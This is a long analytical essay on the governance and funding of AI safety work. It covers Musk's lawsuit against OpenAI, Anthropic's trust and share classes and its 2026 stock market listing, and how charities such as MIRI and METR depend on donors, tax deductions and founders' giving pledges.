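Musk had given OpenAI $38 million, or about $44 million according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, first in California state court and then, in August, in federal court. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had to use them for the purpose he intended, and that its leaders had broken this trust by pursuing profit. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped break the trust.

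According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk wanted the defendants to give up $134 billion in gains and Altman and Brockman to lose their jobs. If he had invested his $38 million on the 2019 terms, which capped returns at 100 times the investment, he could have received at most $3.8 billion. Because he had donated the money, he had to argue that OpenAI had misused it.

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk's lawyer told the jurors that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk had failed to get his way at OpenAI and had sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it at once.

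Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so the trust claim was in time only if he hadn't known of the wrong before August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim only if he hadn't known before August 2022. He said he realised what was happening only in 2022, when he heard that Microsoft planned to invest $10 billion, because nobody would invest that much without expecting a large profit.

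OpenAI answered with evidence that Musk had known much earlier. He had taken part in the 2017 talks about a for-profit arm, and OpenAI had announced the capped-profit company in 2019. When Microsoft got an exclusive licence to an OpenAI language model in 2020, Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "the opposite of open". Musk replied that capped returns were compatible with a charity, and that Altman had later reassured him. According to Finet, the jury concluded that Musk had known before 2021.

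Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it or whether Microsoft had helped. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business. The verdict therefore does not establish whether OpenAI kept its promises.

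Musk said he would appeal against what he called a "calendar technicality". The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). The trial had covered only three of his dozens of claims, so his lawyer planned to ask for permission to appeal before the court dealt with the others.

The case shows how little a donor can do once a charity changes direction. Musk could afford years of litigation and had helped to found the organisation, yet he lost without a ruling on his main complaint. A donor who gave $1,000 would have had no realistic chance. Jennings and Bonta, who were not part of Musk's case, obtained more from OpenAI in a year of negotiation. The verdict does not stop them from suing if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them.

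### The postponed stock market listing

OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, a week after Anthropic did (Grinstein, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*, 8 June 2026). A confidential filing lets the US market regulator review a company's accounts before the public sees them, and does not commit the company to listing. Some observers expected OpenAI to list by the end of the year, at a value of up to $1 trillion.

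In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). He called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public and said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N shares and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing. The foundation would have to approve any change that specifically weakened the Class N shares, so its own directors will largely decide whether these protections survive.

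A listing would also let the foundation sell shares more easily and spend the money on its mission. But each sale would reduce the number of votes against removing a director, unless the buyer voted the same way as the foundation.

### The power of a charity that others can leave

In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to reverse the decision within days. Kolter's committee has since used a narrower power, to delay a model, and its delays were not overturned. The outcomes most likely differed because a short delay barely affects the value of employees' shares, while losing Altman seemed to threaten all of it.

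Nobody has yet tested the cases in between. If the committee held back OpenAI's best model for a year while competitors released theirs, researchers could leave for those competitors and investors could refuse to fund the next model. The committee would still have the legal authority to do this, as the board did in 2023. But it would also need employees to agree with the decision, or at least trust the people who made it, and part-time directors without their own staff will find it hard to win that trust.

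The foundation is in a better position than the 2022 charity, which had $19 million. It can afford to hire its own experts and could pay them enough to compete with the company. But its wealth also gives it a new reason to hesitate over safety decisions that would lower OpenAI's value. A 10 percent drop would cost the foundation about $20 billion that it could otherwise spend on good causes. The warrant strengthens this reason, because it pays out only if the share price rises tenfold by 2040. The agreements forbid the company's directors to consider shareholders' profits in such decisions, but the foundation, which appoints those directors, is now one of the largest shareholders.

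## Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust

Dario Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice president of research in December 2020. The following year he, his sister Daniela and several former colleagues founded Anthropic. Unlike OpenAI, it was a public benefit corporation (PBC) from the start, and no charity controls it. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic has the right to elect most of the company's directors.

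### Why the founders chose a company

Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its leaders about how to do business responsibly, not because OpenAI sold its technology or made a deal with Microsoft. He thought starting something new would be more productive than continuing to argue with someone else's vision.

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it built large models because it expected many of the most serious safety problems to appear only in models close to human ability. Researchers who worked on small models might therefore study the wrong problems. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In one of Anthropic's methods, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, which a weak model can't do well.

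Training such models costs far more than AI safety charities had ever raised. Anthropic's first funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn in May 2021, raised $124 million. Tallinn might have given money to a charity instead, but Amazon and Google, which later invested billions, probably would not have donated on that scale.

Safety researchers can now study the most capable models without building their own, under arrangements like OpenAI's with METR. But OpenAI decides who gets access and can withdraw it. Nobody offered outsiders such access in 2021.

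### Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

Anthropic warns that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but it also competes to build the most advanced AI. Critics say that each model it releases pushes rivals to release a better one sooner, and that much of the money it raises is spent on chips for the next model. MIRI wants all such development to stop, so it can't regard a careful competitor as a solution.

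Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 gave the critics more evidence. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Yudkowsky's seed AI was meant to improve itself in much the same way.

Anthropic replies that its rivals would build the technology anyway. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. In version 3.0, published in early 2026, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic also hopes rivals will copy its precautions. It published the first version of the policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published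 similar frameworks within nine months.

The reply is less convincing now that Anthropic competes for the lead. When it was following other companies, it could reasonably say that it wasn't setting the pace. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, and it released Claude in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A simple calculation shows the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose safety researchers would have had five years to prepare for AI more intelligent than people, and competition from Anthropic shortens this to four and a half. To make up for the lost 10 percent, Anthropic has to make the whole field about 11 percent more productive. If it shortens the five years to three, it has to make the field 67 percent more productive. The first target looks achievable for a company that can pay for far more safety research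 than any charity, but the second looks very hard. Nobody has a good estimate of how much time Anthropic has cost the field, if any. The calculation also treats every year as equally useful, whereas Anthropic thinks researchers learn most once they have a capable model to study.

### What the directors owe, and who can sue

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states that the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit, which is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good.

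The duty gives directors more freedom than they would have in an ordinary company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that refusing would have broken the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a PBC could have taken the public's interest into account.

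Under Delaware law, a court will accept how the directors of a public benefit corporation balance its competing interests unless they were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or made a decision that no person of sound judgement would approve. Anthropic's board could therefore withdraw a profitable model because it might be dangerous, or keep selling it because the board judged the danger small, and a court would probably accept either decision. OpenAI's directors have less freedom, because on safety and security they may consider only the mission.

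Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. At a listed company, those suing must together own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Two percent of Anthropic would cost about $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, which is about 24,100 shares at the listing price of $83. Someone harmed by one of Anthropic's models might sue for damages but could not sue to enforce the mission. No attorney general supervises a PBC's mission the way those of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's charity.

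Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thought the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She also described Silicon Valley as a bubble whose members sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. Executives who expect AI to cure cancer might count building it faster as a public benefit, and the mission would then do little to slow them down.

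Anthropic says in the filing that it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help ensure that its managers balance these goals responsibly. The protection therefore depends more on who chooses the directors than on the legal duty.

### How the trust chooses directors

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, when it closed its third large funding round. It issued Class T shares, which only the trust may hold. These shares carry no right to profits, but they let the trustees elect and remove certain directors. The number of these directors was to rise gradually, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the company's outside lawyers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

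The trust can now elect four of the seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of those four seats has an additional approval requirement. This could matter in a dispute, because the other three would not be a majority of the board.

The trust has not always used its full power. Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted that its directors became a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Another of its directors resigned in May. The seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a LessWrong user. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including both Amodeis, and the chief executive normally broke ties. The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others for about five months, although the trust could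 have restored their majority by filling the seat.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. At the time of the listing, there were four trustees and one vacancy:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell.
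- Richard Fontaine runs a think tank on national security.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

None of the current trustees is known mainly for AI safety research. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also sat on Ought's board, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees can recognise a badly run company, but they may need outside advice to judge whether a new model is hiding its goals. Their independence is easier to defend because they have no financial interest in Anthropic, whereas most of OpenAI's foundation directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise.

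Before the listing, Anthropic also had to warn the trust about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could not forbid the transfer directly, but it would have had time to speak to its directors or replace them.

### The founders' single share

At the listing, Anthropic gave its seven co-founders a new kind of control through a company they jointly own. That company holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to protect the co-founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

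| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust, through one share | No | Elects four of seven directors |
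| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote elects the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders can fill all three seats, but they can't use the Class F share to elect a majority of the board.

According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders must mostly agree on how to use the Class F share. If they can't, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, three founders might support a proposal while three oppose it and one abstains. If 60 percent of the Class A votes are in favour, 60 percent of the Class F votes also count in favour, and the proposal passes.

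Founders normally lose votes as they sell or give away shares. Anthropic's founders have promised most of their equity to charity, and the Class F share lets them do this without giving up control. That share disappears if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven founders left in it for 90 days. The Class A shareholders would then choose three directors, and the trust would still choose four. Unlike the founders' share, the trust's share has no expiry date.

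### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic described the trust in 2023 as an experiment and let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not say how large it had to be. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the listing, that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust.

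Loops found no such provision in the company's charter as it stood in early October. The charter allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one, but only if the trust agreed. Loops concluded that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust's own agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement, or a voting agreement that might govern how the trust appoints directors. A safety researcher deciding whether to work at Anthropic could therefore read that the trust was independent, but not how it could be abolished.

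Fried and Reiter (2026) compared the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune, they think Anthropic has the better model, though it has not resolved the conflict between mission and profit. Their paper refers to the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept control of its social mission after Unilever bought the business, and then fought Unilever for years. Investors who can end the trust are less likely to get stuck in such a fight, but that power is a weakness for someone who wants the trust to resist investors.

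Mowshowitz reads the October filing as moving this power to insiders, and writes that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The filing's cover page is consistent with his reading but doesn't confirm it. It gives the founders a majority of the general vote and creates Class E shares, which let employees vote on "certain limited matters". It doesn't state whether these include overruling the trust, or how large a majority the employees would need. The trust's independence would depend on whether that threshold is a bare majority of employees or, say, 85 percent.

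If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used to bring back Sam Altman. Employees may protect the mission better than outside investors would, because many joined Anthropic for its work on safety. But they also own shares and options worth a lot of money, so they would be most tempted to overrule the trust when it wanted to do something expensive.

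### A safety measure that costs a quarter's revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose its researchers find that its best model sometimes hides its intentions, and that withdrawing and retraining it would cost the company the same amount.

As chief executive, Amodei can order the model's withdrawal, but the board will probably have to approve a decision this large. The founders' votes protect him from angry shareholders, who can't replace the directors. The trust's four directors are a majority and could still stop him, and they are not necessarily the more cautious side. They have the same duty as the other three to consider shareholders' money, and a director from the business world might think $16.8 billion too much to pay for a problem found only in tests.

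If Amodei refuses to withdraw the model, the trustees can't order him to do so. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. But if all four of the trust's directors favour withdrawal, they can outvote the other three, and the board can dismiss Amodei as chief executive if he disobeys. If the four side with Amodei, the trustees can replace them with people who take the danger more seriously. Replacing them might take weeks, while customers go on using the model. OpenAI's safety committee can act faster, because it can block a release itself.

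If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, the founders would then have to accept the decision, resign, or try to overrule the trust with the employees' help. Even without a vote, the threat of mass resignations could force the trust to give way. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who gets to say no when safety and profit conflict. Formally, the trust does, provided it fills all its seats and the staff don't revolt.

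Public shareholders could not order or prevent the withdrawal. They could sell their shares. If they owned enough, they could also sue, but they would have to show that no sensible board could have made the same choice.

Anthropic could afford the $16.8 billion loss, though it equals about nine quarters of operating profit at that quarter's rate, when the adjusted operating margin was 11 percent. Mowshowitz puts the company's funds before the listing at $131 billion, and it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The loss would use up about 7 percent of the combined amount.

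Losing that much every quarter would be more serious. Zinner reports that Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year after September 2026, probably nearly all of it for computing. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total only $67.2 billion. Anthropic has savings and its revenue is growing fast, but its longer-term contracts come to roughly $900 billion. To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs its next models to sell, even if no investor can vote against its directors.

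### What the mission has cost so far

Anthropic has given up revenue for its principles several times, though never on this scale. In 2022 it kept Claude for research and lost the chance to release a popular chatbot before OpenAI did. The value of that chance is unknown, because Claude might not have become as popular as ChatGPT. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, and Amodei later estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. That was a noticeable sum for Anthropic at the time, but would be only a few percent of one quarter's revenue a year later.

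Its best-known sacrifice came in a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. When Amodei would not remove these restrictions, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could also keep Claude out of military contractors' work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

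The contract was worth about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The quarrel with the government could cost more, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) still counted "Trump risk" among the main points of the October filing. The quarrel also won Anthropic admirers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. The net cost may therefore have been small, but Amodei could not have known that when he refused.

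In other cases Anthropic put money or competition first. In 2025 it decided to seek investment from Gulf states, and Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Early versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. Around the time of the Pentagon dispute, version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as confirming that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company.

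Keeping a promise to pause unilaterally would have cost Anthropic far more than keeping its restrictions on military use. Anthropic has a serious argument for dropping the promise, but doing so also means that customers and investors no longer have to worry about the most expensive thing the mission could have required.

Amodei and his managers took the public lead in all of these decisions. The decisions are evidence of what the founders will give up for the mission, but little evidence of whether the trust could make them give up more. The trust has had no publicly known fight with management, either because the two agree or because the trust has not tried to stop anything.

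### The listing and what shareholders bought

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at $111.50, briefly valuing it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at $88.91 the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

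Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. The $117 billion that Anthropic kept from the whole transaction is more than 800 times what OpenAI raised in donations in its first four years. Most of it will probably go on computing, not safety research, so the listing is evidence that a company can raise more money than a nonprofit, but weaker evidence that the money helps the mission.

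Investors accepted very little control in return. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, all in Class N shares without ordinary votes. Their shares were worth about $420 billion at the listing price, but they could not vote for directors, so they had none of the voting control that Yudkowsky feared in 2002. They do have influence as suppliers, because their contracts set conditions for financing and computing power, but Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used such rights to pressure Anthropic.

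Members of the public who buy Class A shares can vote, share in any profits and sell at any time. Delaware law also entitles shareholders to a report at least every two years on how the company has pursued its public benefit. But according to the filing, these public shareholders generally can't affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". They can't remove Amodei, abandon the mission or accept a takeover bid that the founders oppose.

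Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures by the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4 points. This record helps to explain why investors did not insist on more votes at Anthropic. It doesn't show that founder control makes companies more valuable, because the most promising companies can most easily persuade investors to accept it.

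Few other PBCs are listed, and all of them are much smaller. The largest is Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies and was worth about $40 billion, according to The Information. It went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. Others include Warby Parker, a retailer that gives away glasses as it sells them, and Lemonade, an insurer that donates part of its unclaimed premiums to charities its customers choose. Both can do more good by selling more, so their directors rarely have to choose between profit and the public benefit. Anthropic's directors might have to stop selling the company's best product, and no listed PBC has shown how its shareholders would react to that.

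## How donations support nonprofits, and how company fortunes now supply them

A research charity can't sell shares as Anthropic did, so it needs donors. AI safety charities have mostly depended on a few, many of whom got rich from technology companies. Anthropic's listing could now add thousands more donors.

### One donor and up to half the income

In early 2011, staff told Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute cost about $500,000 a year to run. Peter Thiel had donated $250,000, between 36 and 50 percent of the institute's income over the previous year. Without his donation or a replacement, it would have fallen $50,000 to $250,000 short each year.

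A charity that depends on donations has good reason to favour whatever attracts donors. The institute's fellows programme, which brought people in for a few months at a time, cost about $15,000 a month, and the staff said it had almost paid for itself in donations. Running it made financial sense, but a programme that attracts donors can continue after it stops being useful to the research, just as a product that attracts customers can.

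At the time, the institute's staff wanted only a small surplus so that they could hire a good researcher if one turned up. They thought a project to build friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork and did not yet have the team.

### Karnofsky's case against giving

Karnofsky had asked the staff what GiveWell should tell people who already gave to the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he answered that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating, although he accepted that it should have some funding.

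Karnofsky doubted the institute's plan to work out which goals would make a superhuman AI friendly before anyone built one. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent even if the designers believed their argument was airtight and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed no experiments before the attempt that had to succeed.

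He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent, in Karnofsky's terms, carries out the best-scoring action itself. He believed that a very intelligent tool was possible and could even help people work out how to make an agent safe. The institute had published almost nothing on the idea, and he feared that by concentrating on agents it was making a catastrophe more likely.

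His other complaints were that the organisation had few achievements an outsider could check and several habits he associated with ineffective charities. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of preventing human extinction would justify a donation. He rejected this argument, and so did the institute's own staff.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and largely agreed. He wrote that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, and that the institute had never answered the incorrect ones in clear writing. He said he was working on both problems. In a separate reply, Yudkowsky defended the research, arguing that a superhuman plan could be dangerous even if a program only displayed it, because people might carry it out without foreseeing its effects.

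Karnofsky was partly right about tools. The first widely used language models answered questions and left decisions to people. But customers wanted the work done for them, so AI companies soon turned the same models into agents, and the safer design was standard for only a few years.

A donor who reads this closely can hold a charity to account. The institute had almost nothing to sell, so customers could not do the same. The institute also had more to gain from answering Karnofsky than it could have known in 2012. He later helped run Open Philanthropy, which gave the institute about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*.

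### MIRI's shrinking reserves

Longterm Wiki estimates that MIRI, as the institute is now called, raised about $55 million between 2000 and 2025. About $15 million of this came from a single cryptocurrency gift in 2021. That gift and Open Philanthropy's grants together make up more than half of the estimated total.

Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 allowed MIRI to go six years without a fundraiser. It considered one in 2024 but still had just over two years of reserves, the minimum it aims for. Its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) fell from $19.7 million at the end of 2023 to $15.2 million a year later. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025), donors had restricted $6.3 million of that $15.2 million to particular purposes or periods.

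In December 2025 MIRI asked the public for $6 million. MIRI (2025) reported that donors gave just over $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, had promised to match the first $1.6 million, and its match brought the total to $3.4 million.

Before the fundraiser, MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and to end the year with $10 million in reserves if it raised nothing more. The $3.4 million would bring its reserves to about $13.4 million. At its expected 2026 spending of about $8 million a year, that would last about 20 months without new gifts, less than its two-year minimum.

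MIRI is still better off than many research charities. Forethought, which studies how society could get safely through the arrival of superintelligent AI, had enough money for about one more year when it asked donors for $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). A charity with only a year's money can hardly promise a new researcher a three-year project.

### When a donor's company collapses

In 2022 many AI safety groups thought they had found a donor who would solve this problem. Sam Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire through FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and in February he and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. By September the fund had committed more than $160 million. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised.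 Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Some charities also lost money they had already received. The managers who took over the bankrupt exchange asked recipients to return their grants so that it could repay its customers. Effective Ventures, a group of charities in Britain and the US, agreed to return about $27 million.

Anthropic fared much better than the charities. FTX had invested $500 million in it in 2022 and received shares in return, so FTX's bankruptcy managers had no need to ask for the money back. They sold the shares to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. An investor's bankruptcy can leave a company short of money for its next funding round, but the company can normally keep what it was paid for shares issued at a fair price.

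Effective altruism, a movement popular among AI safety donors, tries to work out where a donation does the most good. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The movement's charities can spread their funding only if there are enough donors, and in 2026 Ronak Mehta still counted essentially one large funder in AI safety.

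### Work that nobody will buy

Despite these risks, some AI safety work has to rely on donations because no customer would pay for it. MIRI's campaign to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI is an example. An AI company that funded it would be paying to shut itself down, and most other businesses want better AI.

Donors can also pay for research that its authors would rather not publish. When Karnofsky suggested in 2011 that the institute patent or sell some of its ideas, the staff answered that anything useful for building general AI might help someone build an unfriendly one. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default. A company that sold and published nothing would struggle to find investors. But secrecy also deprives donors of most of the evidence they could use to judge the work, and a lack of such evidence was Karnofsky's original complaint.

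Donations are also useful to organisations that judge AI companies. METR, a charity, tests what the most capable AI models can do without human help and whether that makes them dangerous. It has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for these evaluations, although it has used free access to their models and free computing credits. Its 2024 accounts are consistent with that policy. It took in $13.6 million, with 99.7 percent from contributions and nothing from fees for its services, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

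If METR had instead charged each of four AI companies $2 million a year, roughly enough to cover its $8.2 million in expenses, a report that angered one of them could have cost it a quarter of its income. Without such fees, METR's staff can publish an unwelcome result and still expect their salaries next month. The policy doesn't make METR fully independent, because a company can still refuse to let it test the next model. METR also depends on its donors, since it had only $5.4 million in net assets at the end of 2024, or about eight months of spending.

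### What the tax deduction adds

Carol's calculation for Manifund put the tax advantage of giving to a charity at 59 percent for a donor in the 37 percent bracket. A donor willing to end up $100,000 poorer can provide $100,000 to a company or about $158,700 to a charity, because the deduction saves them 37 percent of the charitable gift, or $58,700. Since the start of 2026, US law has limited the saving to 35 percent for people in that bracket, which reduces the advantage to 54 percent.

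The advantage is larger for people who give shares that have risen in value, as most employees of a successful AI company can. An employee who sells shares that cost almost nothing and are now worth $100,000 would keep about $76,200 after federal tax on the gain, at the top rate of 23.8 percent. If the employee has held the shares for over a year and gives them to a charity instead, nobody pays that tax, and the deduction saves the employee up to $35,000. With the full saving, the employee is about $41,200 worse off than if they had sold the shares and kept the money, and the charity gets the full $100,000.

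Very large donors can't use all of the deduction. Someone with an income of $1 million can generally deduct no more than $300,000 of donated shares in a year and has five more years to deduct the rest. Founders who give away billions will lose most of the deduction, though they still avoid tax on the shares' gain in value.

None of this helps a safety company that wants investment, but its investors may get their money back. A donor considering both is choosing between a $158,700 donation that won't be returned and a $100,000 investment that might be, and could then fund something else.

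### Fortunes made in other industries

Most of the field's largest donors made their money by founding companies unrelated to AI safety. Thiel co-founded PayPal, Tallinn helped found Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, formed the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The Associated Press reports that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to AI safety, global health, animal welfare and the effective altruism community.

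Tallinn and Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, and part of what they can give now depends on its success. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it, according to a spokesperson. If that nonprofit still holds the shares, the amount it can give rises and falls with their value.

These careers are good evidence that AI safety charities need somebody to get rich, but not that this person has to be an AI safety researcher. PayPal, Skype and Facebook would have made their founders rich even if the Singularity Institute had never existed, and the institute received money from these fortunes without losing any researchers to the companies. Anthropic is the first company founded by AI safety researchers to produce fortunes on this scale.

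### Pledged, transferred and spent

Anthropic's money for good causes comes from its founders, its employees and the company itself, and very little of it has reached a charity.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83. A month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put it at about $79 billion, using the price of the last private funding round. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its stock market filing. The founders have not decided when to give, how much at a time or to whom. They also can't transfer most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, although some become available after about six months.

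Some evidence suggests they mean it. As doctoral students, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, discussed which charities do the most good, and in 2010 Amodei explained his own donations in a post for GiveWell's blog. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The company has set up the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and given it 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the total, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2 percent to the fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline is the listing price, the first increase would come at $124.50 a share and add about $45 billion.

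Anthropic has moved these shares out of its ordinary accounts but still controls them, because the fund is a company it wholly owns. It chose a company over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people. A charity would have had to use the shares for charitable purposes, under the oversight of a state attorney general. Anthropic has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations, but it hasn't announced when the fund will start paying out or published full details of who will make the fund's decisions.

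About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity. The company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion when the shares traded at about $95, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*. If both estimates are right, the company adds an average of about 2.3 shares for each one pledged, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares come from longer-serving employees.

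The match makes giving very cheap for those staff. The employee in the tax example could give up $41,200 and send a charity $400,000 in shares, almost ten dollars for each dollar given up. An employee who invested in a safety start-up instead would get neither the match nor the deduction, so in this case the incentives strongly favour nonprofits.

Anthropic's other shareholders pay for the match and the fund, because new shares make each existing share a smaller part of the company. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that Anthropic has already recorded a large charge for its giving. The matching shares give the charities no votes in the company. Such shares generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).

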